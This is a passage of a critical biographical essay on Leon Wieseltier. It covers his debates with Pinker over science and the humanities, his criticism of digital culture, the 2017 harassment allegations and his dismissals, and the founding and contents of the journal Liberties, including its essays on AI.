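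Wieseltier and Pinker also disagreed about progress. Wieseltier had argued that scientists no longer need to read Aristotle's science, while philosophers still read his philosophy. Pinker pointed out that philosophers have discarded the old defences of slavery as errors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took Pinker's side in *Dennett on Wieseltier V. Pinker in The New Republic*, published by Edge. He cited centuries of scholarship that had corrected and enlarged the understanding of old texts. These claims are compatible, since a modern editor of Homer knows more about the *Iliad* than an editor of 1700 did, but no later poem has made it obsolete.

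When Pinker accused him of building fences, Wieseltier agreed that he favoured a "two-state solution" with porous borders. He accepted that scientists could say what they liked about literature, but thought that what they said might be trivial. He had already written that a scientific reading of a plot could be "both true and marginal". This position is more reasonable, but much weaker, than the claim that one realm's categories cannot explain another's. If science can explain something about a novel, critics have to work out how much in each case, and cannot settle the question in advance with a general doctrine about realms.

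Pinker and Wieseltier disagreed less about values than they seemed to. Pinker wrote that scientific facts "do not by themselves dictate values", though they rule some out. He favoured a morality that maximises the flourishing of humans and other sentient beings, and he derived it from the facts together with "a few unexceptionable convictions", such as that everyone values their own welfare. Even if they do, it takes a further moral premise to conclude that anyone should care about other people's welfare. Pinker therefore needed a judgment from outside science, as Wieseltier said everybody does.

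### "Among the Disrupted"

The New York Times Book Review published "Among the Disrupted" in January 2015, a month after Wieseltier resigned from The New Republic. He had made most of its points in earlier pieces, often more fully.

Wieseltier's economic complaint about what digital business was doing to writers and bookshops goes back at least to *Going to Melody* (Wieseltier, 2012). Melody Records, the Washington shop where he had bought music for thirty years, was closing. He blamed Price Check, an Amazon app that let customers scan an item in a shop and offered them a discount for buying it from Amazon instead. He thought some businesses were public goods, and that destroying them for profit could be economically legitimate and still wrong. He especially valued browsing. "When you search, you find what you were looking for," he wrote, whereas a person who browses finds something else.

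Wieseltier had identified a real loss, because Amazon's prices did not reflect what people learned in the shop without buying anything. But he didn't say who should pay to keep the shop open. He argued that a neighbourhood record store is convenient too, which is true in central Washington but not for someone who lives a hundred miles from one.

He also distinguished information from knowledge. At Brandeis he had cited a medieval Jewish thinker who wondered why God did not simply tell people the truth about everything. The answer was that people who were merely told it would not really know it. Wieseltier concluded that knowledge takes time and method. His conclusion fits a proof or a poem better than it fits most of what people know, which they have learned by trusting someone else. He acknowledged this reliance on trust in *Reason and the Republic of Opinion*, written for The New Republic's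 centenary in 2014. Citizens who are not climatologists still have to take a position on the climate, he wrote, and "must support what we cannot ourselves verify".

The 2015 essay again opposed technologism rather than technology. "The character of our society cannot be determined by engineers," Wieseltier wrote, in a passage that Jill O'Neill quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. O'Neill thought that he undervalued newer forms of publication, and singled out his exclamation "What a voluptuous device paper is!" She answered that communication is mainly about conveying understanding between minds, whatever the medium. A reader who worked in educational technology defended him. The reader constantly saw products designed on the assumption that a machine could measure all thinking, and took this assumption to be Wieseltier's real target.

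O'Neill had some reason for her suspicion. Wieseltier wrote in *Voluminous* (2012), a column about packing up his office, that Google Books might hold every title he owned and still not hold his library. He meant that the markings and wear in his copies recorded his own life. That is a good reason for him to keep them, but not for anyone else to prefer paper.

Wieseltier opposed technologism in the name of humanism, by which he meant the defence of human inwardness, moral judgment and the humanities as sources of knowledge. Pinker also called himself a humanist, but he meant a concern for the welfare of sentient beings, informed by science. A hospital that cured more patients would satisfy Pinker's humanism, while Wieseltier would presumably welcome the cures but also ask whether anyone there understood what it was like to be ill.

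His criticism of posthumanism, the idea that people will or should pass beyond the present human condition, also dates from Brandeis. He mocked thinkers who expected growing computer power to free people from the limits of body and mind until nothing distinguished humans from machines. "La Mettrie lives in Silicon Valley," he said, referring to the eighteenth-century French physician who described man as a machine. He called the prospect "an abolition of the human". His objection concerns whether such a change would be good, so showing that it is possible would not refute him.

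### Nostalgia and the digital humanities

Many readers found the 2015 essay nostalgic. O'Neill reported that people on Twitter mostly took it for the ranting of a grumpy old man. The Institute for the Future of the Book's *an unintentional epigraph for an age gone missing* (2015), however, found "value hidden in the nostalgia" and asked what people would want to take with them as they left the age of print.

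Wieseltier had already defended nostalgia while he was at The New Republic, in a *Washington Diarist* column called "Scratches". He described his delight at hearing the scratches of an old Dizzy Gillespie record on a CD. He admitted that nostalgia narrows a person's interests, but argued that comparing the present with the past can expose what the present lacks. "A longing may contain an analysis," he wrote. That may be true, but a fair analysis has to count gains as well as losses. Wieseltier mourned second-hand bookshops, large cinema screens and privacy, and said very little about what people had received in exchange.

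Scholars in the digital humanities (DH), who use computers to study texts and history, objected more specifically. In *Leon Wieseltier writing about DH is like Maureen Dowd writing about hash brownies*, a reply on a historian's blog at Emory University, a self-described longtime Wieseltier cynic wrote that the essay confirmed almost every cliché about the humanities as "technophobic, insular, and reactionary".

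In his reply to Pinker, Wieseltier had predicted that the new tools would "transform and benefit" the humanities but might also damage them, so "technophobic" is too strong. He objected mainly that a pattern in the data can show what happened but not why, so scholars would still have to interpret it.

Practitioners can agree with that. On the blog that published *Is "Reiwa" 令和 Authoritarian?* (2019), the historian Mark Ravina and a student, TJ Greer, compared word counts from 67 lists of demands by student protesters and 23 replies from university administrations. Students often wrote "increase", and administrators often wrote "respect". Ravina and Greer then read the documents and found students asking for more money while administrators asked for mutual respect. Ravina wrote that word counts are good at finding outliers but "less helpful for understanding texts", and he was "somewhat cynical"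 about sentiment analysis. But he and Greer had used the counts to decide where to look, and Wieseltier gave little credit to that use of numbers.

### The argument about attention

In June 2015 Wieseltier told a conference of Jewish librarians that digital technology was "the most sustained assault on human attention ever devised". He had used nearly the same words at Brandeis two years earlier. In the conversation, which Moment (2015) published, he accepted that a paragraph is the same on paper or on a Kindle. He worried more about speed, because reading is slow and the Jewish tradition depends on long study of texts. Every realm has its own pace, he said, and people were letting the pace of one realm take over all the others. As a graduate student he had refused a telephone that could dial a whole number with one button, telling the installer, "I have time for all seven buttons."

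It is hard to deny that some activities, such as studying the Talmud, need slow attention. Whether digital devices have made people less capable of it is a factual question, and Wieseltier offered only his own observation as evidence. Pinker's complaint about the scripture claim applies here too.

His own habits complicate the argument. He fondly told the librarians that he had a desk beside the Judaica shelves at Harvard, and that browsing them distracted him so badly that he asked to move to the Chinese collection. But when an interviewer for Prospect described people reading *Ulysses* on devices that linked the text to notes and companions, he called it "just promiscuous". In both cases, readers are following their curiosity away from the page in front of them. Wieseltier could have said that the shelf leads to whole books and the link to fragments, but then he would be objecting to where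 the distraction leads rather than to distraction itself.

### Whether resentment explains it

Wieseltier was criticizing digital culture before he left The New Republic. In a June 2013 interview with Prospect, he distinguished science from scientism, set out his doctrine of realms and complained about Twitter. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, had by then owned The New Republic for over a year, and Wieseltier said in the interview that he had "perfect freedom" at the magazine and had been "unusually happy" there. He published his best-known attack on digital culture a month after leaving, which could look like a grudge, but the interview suggests that his views did not originate in one.

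As an employee, Wieseltier may have had reasons to say so in public. In February 2013, RealClearBooks' *Can Leon Wieseltier Survive at New Republic?* already questioned his future under Hughes. But the column on Melody Records appeared in the issue of 2 February 2012, a month before Hughes bought the magazine. Any personal grievance behind it was on behalf of the shop's owner, a friend who had donated in memory of Wieseltier's father, whose own furniture shops had failed.

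Resentment better explains some of what came later. In the centenary essay, Wieseltier wrote that it was beneath the dignity of writers to let anyone call their work "content", when Hughes was asking his editors for content. The quarrel at the magazine probably sharpened his language about business and determined when "Among the Disrupted" appeared, but he had worked out the arguments about science and value before the quarrel began.

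## Brookings, The Atlantic, the 2017 dismissals and the founding of Liberties

After Wieseltier resigned from The New Republic, The Atlantic made him a contributing editor and critic, and Brookings made him its Isaiah Berlin Senior Fellow in Culture and Policy, a post named after his Oxford teacher. Both positions let him write and speak, but neither gave him a magazine to edit. His main work for three decades had been choosing books and reviewers, and to do that again he needed a publication and funding.

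Wieseltier found a backer in Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of the Apple co-founder Steve Jobs. Klion writes that he started work in 2015 on a quarterly called Idea, which she would finance. When the plan became public in January 2016, the magazine's subject was the effect of technology on people's lives. Wieseltier, a critic of technologism, would therefore be writing about technology with money from Apple. A patron can pay for criticism of the industry that made her rich, but Hughes had also arrived at The New Republic with good intentions, and nobody could know how Powell Jobs would react to an essay she disliked. She cancelled the magazine for a different reason before it published an issue.

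### October 2017

In October 2017, soon after the first published accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, an online list of men in the media accused of sexual misconduct circulated widely. It included Wieseltier. On 24 October The New York Times reported that several women who had worked with him at The New Republic accused him of sexual harassment. Some said he had kissed them on the mouth, sometimes in front of other staff. Others said he talked about his sex life, pressed them for details of theirs, made passes at them and complained that their dresses were too loose. One woman recalled that when she came to work in a miniskirt, he thanked her for it in a note, and that she gave up wearing skirts to the office.

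Wieseltier admitted to "offenses against some of my colleagues in the past". He said he was ashamed to have made anyone feel demeaned, and promised the women, "I will not waste this reckoning." According to ArtsJournal's *Leon Wieseltier, Chastened, Is Starting A New Magazine After All*, a summary of an Air Mail article, he denied none of the allegations.

He lost all three positions. Powell Jobs withdrew her money from Idea on the day of the Times report. Brookings suspended him without pay on 25 October, Erik Wemple reported in The Washington Post. Some later biographies say instead that Brookings fired him, and Paul Baumann, a former editor of the Catholic magazine Commonweal, writes that Wieseltier lost the post because of the accusations. The Atlantic clearly dismissed him; its editor in chief, Jeffrey Goldberg, told the staff on 27 October that the magazine was severing its ties with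 him.

The Atlantic also published an account by Michelle Cottle, who had worked under Wieseltier at The New Republic. In passages that Commonweal quotes, she distinguished his behaviour from Weinstein's. She wrote that nobody she spoke to had ever been physically afraid of him, but that some had feared his power to ruin their careers, which no one doubted. She had wanted to stay in his favour partly from fear and partly because he could be charming, funny and brilliant, and had told herself "his low-level lechery was simply the cost."

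Sarah Wildman, a former assistant editor, wrote in Vox that when she complained, her superiors did not exactly disbelieve her, but "in the end, I was dismissed." She wrote that this was in many ways worse than the incident itself. She also wrote that women at the magazine knew they were much less likely to be promoted than the men, and put up with more than they were comfortable with to stay in contention. Klion quotes Peter Beinart, who had edited the front of the magazine, as writing that men ran The New Republic and "Leon's behavior helped keep it that way."

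These accounts also affect how much credit Wieseltier deserves as an editor. His admirers praised the back of the book for its standards, and an editor with high standards should want the widest choice of talent. If Wildman and Beinart are right, the magazine was driving away some of the people it should have promoted.

The New Republic's management had known of at least one case before Wieseltier left. In 2014 an outside lawyer investigated a complaint by a woman who worked in the magazine's office building, and substantiated her allegations of unwanted advances and harassment. Hughes later said he had ordered Wieseltier to stop all communication with her and had told him of the magazine's "zero-tolerance policy". Wieseltier kept his job until he resigned that December over Franklin Foer's removal.

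Wieseltier returned to the subject indirectly in an essay that closed the first issue of Liberties in 2020. In a passage Klion quotes, he wrote that another person knows things about him that he does not, "because she sees me as I cannot, or will not, see myself". He argued that people understand themselves and each other so badly that they urgently need tolerance and forgiveness. But he also wrote that the judgments of others enlighten us only if they are accurate, and Klion objected that he never identified an inaccurate one. The objection is fair, because the women had described particular things he did, while his point about self-knowledge applies to everyone.

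### A magazine that is a charity

In September 2018, less than a year after the dismissals, the Mexican magazine Letras Libres published an essay by Wieseltier (2018), *La gran calumnia contra el liberalismo* ("The great slander against liberalism"). It defended liberalism, the cause that Liberties would take up. Wieseltier counted those who fear redemptions and redeemers as liberals. Liberalism had survived fascism and communism, he wrote, but many of its present opponents were heirs of those enemies, and liberals would have to defend their principles again from the beginning.

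Wieseltier got the money for Liberties from Alfred Moses, a 91-year-old retired lawyer and former American ambassador to Romania whom he called a "synagogue pal". In a 2020 interview that Klion quotes, Wieseltier said one of Moses's great merits was that "he's not from Silicon Valley". Moses set up the Liberties Journal Foundation with Peter Bass, the head of a trade company, and Bill Reichblum, who had worked in the arts, education and business and became the journal's publisher. Celeste Marcus, who was 24, became managing editor. The foundation announced itself in August 2020 and, in *Contributors and Themes Unveiled for Inaugural Issue* (2020), named 23 contributors to the first issue. They included the novelist David Grossman, the poet Louise Glück and the critic Helen Vendler, as well as a graduate student and a newspaper columnist's assistant.

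In 2014 Hughes had complained that people who called The New Republic a public trust were really describing a charity. Liberties is a charity, because its foundation is a nonprofit. John Judis's objection to Hughes was that an owner who needs a political magazine to make money will change what it publishes. Nobody involved in Liberties can expect a financial return, so that reason for interfering with its contents is gone. The editor still depends on patrons, however. The masthead lists Moses as chair of the foundation's board, and a donor can lose interest as easily as an investor can.

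Klion describes issues of Liberties as 300 to 400 pages long, with plain covers that change colour each time and 15 to 20 writers, some of whom write 10,000 words. The journal has no pictures or advertisements. Its founders called it "decidedly analog" and a book for the coat pocket, and sold single copies for $18.95.

Liberties has since become less analog. In August 2020 the foundation described the journal as "in-print only", but by the end of September it had dropped "only" and was inviting readers to follow it on Instagram and Twitter. In late November 2026 Liberties was selling digital subscriptions for $5 a month and offering podcasts, a weekly newsletter and seminars. A year of the digital edition costs $50, the same as the digital and print editions together, so the publisher still seems to want people to take the print copy. Marcus had argued in the second issue that online teaching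 could never replace teaching in person. Wieseltier has since taught Maimonides online from his library in Washington.

None of this contradicts his advice to Brandeis graduates in 2013 to use new technologies for old purposes. Liberties sends its essays to phones but doesn't shorten them for phone readers, so its resistance to the internet is a matter of length and pace.

### The liberal heart

Wieseltier announced that Liberties would work for "the rehabilitation of liberalism", by which he meant a temperament as well as a political programme. He borrowed the phrase "the liberal heart" from Henry James and took it to mean a large, generous and receptive heart. The journal was for the common reader, "who would rather reflect than belong". He had expressed a similar view in *Against Identity*, where he asked people to judge their traditions and not just display them.

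Klion read the first eleven issues almost cover to cover for the left-wing magazine The Nation and thought the politics predictable. He found old contributors to the back of the book, centrist and neoconservative journalists, many professors, and a few of Wieseltier's friends who had died before the journal existed, including Isaiah Berlin. Almost every issue had an essay against "wokeness", and few writers discussed economics or the revival of the labour movement. Distance from daily news did not always lead to better judgment. In early 2021 the law professor Jack Goldsmith predicted that the Supreme Court would narrow the right to abortion without eliminating it, but the court eliminated it in 2022.

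Klion's criticism of Wieseltier's own essays is more damaging, because it judges the editor by the standard he set. Beinart, who often wrote about his religious observance, had given up on a separate Jewish state and come to favour a single state for Israelis and Palestinians. Wieseltier, who still supports two states, mocked this as "just shul-washing" and called it a "timely journey leftwards". (Klion discloses that he has worked with Beinart.) There are serious objections to a single state, but the timing of Beinart's change of mind and its possible convenience for him are not among them. Wieseltier had made this point himself about Thomas Nagel's critics, when he quoted the maxim about accepting the truth from whoever utters it.

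He forgot the maxim again in an essay on abortion politics, in which he complained that the reaction to the court's decision had encouraged a "progressive disenchantment with pregnancy". He argued that a man may discuss childbirth even though he cannot experience it. This follows from his view that ideas do not belong to groups, and Klion, who compared the passage to a men's rights forum, did not refute the argument. But Wieseltier also resorted to name-calling when he called one of the women he disagreed with a "gender commissar".

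His foreign policy views hadn't softened. He called the American withdrawal from Afghanistan a "stupid retreat" and wrote, "Twenty years is not even close to forever." After Russia invaded Ukraine, he wrote a paragraph consisting only of the words "Oh, for a little American hubris". Ukraine is a good case for helping a country defend itself, but it does little to show that a longer occupation of Afghanistan would have succeeded. A reader who doubted Wieseltier after Iraq would want him to argue the two separately.

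Klion did praise some of the essays, singling out Benjamin Moser's "Against Translation", on how English as a world language weakens other cultures and English itself, and Becca Rothfeld's "Sanctimony Literature", on novelists more eager to look good than to find out what goodness is. He conceded that Liberties reliably publishes serious long prose, which most digital start-ups of its time did not. He advised its editors and writers to join their peers online, which is odd given that he had praised the best essays for not depending on the news cycle. He is more convincing when he says that Dissent, n+1, The Point and others also publish long criticism. These magazines resist the internet's habits too, and some engage more with the present than Liberties does.

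Baumann's article in Commonweal is much warmer. He had envied Wieseltier's old New Republic column, though he disagreed with its support for the Iraq war, and he valued Wieseltier as a rare liberal intellectual who took religion seriously. He recalled that more than 25 years earlier, Wieseltier had chaired a discussion of the papacy's treatment of Jews and silenced a hostile audience so that Baumann could defend the Church. When Baumann thanked him for being fair-minded, Wieseltier replied that it had been hard because he was not fair-minded about such things. By protecting a speaker he disagreed with, Wieseltier showed the liberal temperament that Klion found missing, though he seems to have managed this better as a chairman than as a polemicist.

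Baumann suggested that, judging by the reach and quality of Liberties, Wieseltier had perhaps put his reckoning to good use. But he also edited an excellent literary section during the years in which he was harassing colleagues, so the quality of Liberties is no evidence either way about how he treats the people who work for him. Marcus offered more relevant testimony, saying that she had looked into his conduct before accepting the job and concluded that he "just hadn't been the person that they described him to be". However, she was still a teenager when he left The New Republic, and her conclusion is hard to reconcile with his own admission.

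### Malebranche and the case for metaphysics

Baumann ended his article by discussing an essay in which Wieseltier defended metaphysics, the branch of philosophy that asks what is ultimately real. The essay's hero was Nicolas Malebranche, a seventeenth-century French philosopher and priest who was born with a badly deformed spine and suffered physically all his life. Malebranche admired Descartes, who held that mind and body are different kinds of thing. He added that the soul is bound up with God as closely as with the body, so nobody can define a human being without mentioning God. Wieseltier liked that such an abstract thinker still respected matter. Malebranche had written that people should find out whether an apple is good to eat by tasting it, not by reasoning.

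Wieseltier thought that metaphysics begins by separating reality from its appearances, and that it keeps alive questions about God, mind and morality that much contemporary philosophy has dropped, though he did not claim it can answer them all. "Metaphysics is the deepest dissent of our time," he wrote. He was continuing the argument from his defense of Nagel, which had mainly attacked people who thought materialism too obvious to question. This time he described what he enjoyed about the alternative.

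He also admitted to "an absurd tolerance" for the excesses of metaphysics, which he thought erred in the right direction. The admission is candid but strange, because he had accused the biologist H. Allen Orr of fideism for keeping faith with materialism after the arguments for it ran out. Forgiving errors because he likes where they lead is a similar problem. Wieseltier could answer that he was defending metaphysical questions, not Malebranche's solutions to them. But then he has no reason to be more lenient with an extravagant idealist than with an extravagant materialist, who is also trying to say what is real.

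### Writing about AI

The Liberties website carries the banner "There's nothing Artificial about our Intelligence", a joke about the journal being made by people. Its contributors have treated AI more seriously. According to the bookseller Ark, a 2023 issue included "The Technology of Bullshit" by Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and "LiteratureGPT" by the poet and critic Adam Kirsch. In the autumn of 2025, Liberties (2025) advertised an essay by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein "on what AI cannot do, now or ever". A claim about what AI can never do is much harder to defend than one about present software.

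Not all of the journal's writers blame machines for the decline of reading. Ryan Ruby mentioned phones in his essay *Reading and Time*, published in the same issue as Véliz and Kirsch, but he put most of the blame on the economy. He calculated that the 4,347 pages of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* would take about 72 hours at a page a minute, though two or three times that is more realistic given Proust's sentences. After subtracting work, commuting, housework and errands from an office worker's day, he found two or three hours left for reading, friends, exercise and everything on a screen. On his account, many people would struggle to finish Proust even without their phones. Wieseltier, by contrast, had told the librarians in 2015 that digital technology was assaulting human attention.

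In *ChatGPT, Martin Buber's I-It and Ours* (2026), an essay on AI, a friend who has known Wieseltier for nearly half a century recalls watching his online class on Maimonides. A student asked why Wieseltier had warned the class against an introduction by Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who believed that Maimonides had hidden his real views from ordinary readers. Wieseltier replied that Strauss had got Maimonides wrong. The friend agreed, but remembered thinking as a student that Strauss was more reliable on Spinoza. He could not find his copy of Strauss's book, so he asked ChatGPT for a summary, disagreed with it, and was soon debating the chatbot.

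He enjoyed the exchange, which clarified his thoughts and sometimes improved them, and he concluded that much of what people value in intellectual conversation "does not require another consciousness". He particularly liked arguing with something that had no pride, since people often refuse to concede long after they know they have lost.

The friend then tried to fit this experience into the philosophy of Martin Buber, who divided human relations into two kinds. In an I-Thou relation, a person meets another as a free being who is fully present. In an I-It relation, a person uses or studies an object. Unlike Buber's objects, ChatGPT replied, but it risked nothing and did not care whether it persuaded anyone. The friend proposed a third kind, "I-IT", a pun on information technology. He also suspected that Buber's division had always been too rigid, because most human conversation consists of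 argument and explanation and rarely reaches I-Thou. He still thought that real encounters would become rarer and more precious, and advised readers to hold on to Buber.

This is a sensible account of why such conversations can be satisfying, but satisfaction is weak evidence that they are accurate. The friend's main complaint, made after reading a summary and without the book in front of him, was that Strauss had overlooked Spinoza's fear of persecution. That is a surprising charge, because the central idea of *Persecution and the Art of Writing* is that philosophers in danger learned to write between the lines. A human opponent who had read Strauss might have told him to check the book. The lack of ego he valued helps only if the program also keeps disagreeing with him when he is wrong.

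The essay supports one of Wieseltier's older ideas, whatever he thinks of ChatGPT. At Brandeis he had argued that people who are simply told the truth do not really know it. Wieseltier's friend learned little from reading the summary, and began to think only when he objected to it, using what he had learned at Harvard fifty years earlier. A student who had never read Maimonides or Spinoza could have read the same summary and had nothing to say in response.

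These essays are not reliable evidence of Wieseltier's own opinion of AI, since an editor who believes in argument will publish people he disagrees with. A statement from him on the subject is hard to find. The Fall 2026 issue, the journal's twenty-fifth, does not obviously contain one. It includes "A Culture of Counterfeit Reassurance", an essay by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher known for his work on information and AI. According to the journal's summary, Floridi "laments the authority of phony cultural objects", which could describe the products of AI but could equally describe many other things.

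Wieseltier's essay in that issue, *Make Way for Tomorrow*, defends the authority of elders. It begins in 1973, when a pavement lift in New York injured his knee and doctors told him he would need a cane for several months. Wieseltier calls those months a "cognitive expansion" that still benefits him. He was 74 when the essay appeared, and Marcus, whom he had hired at 24, had become the journal's executive editor.
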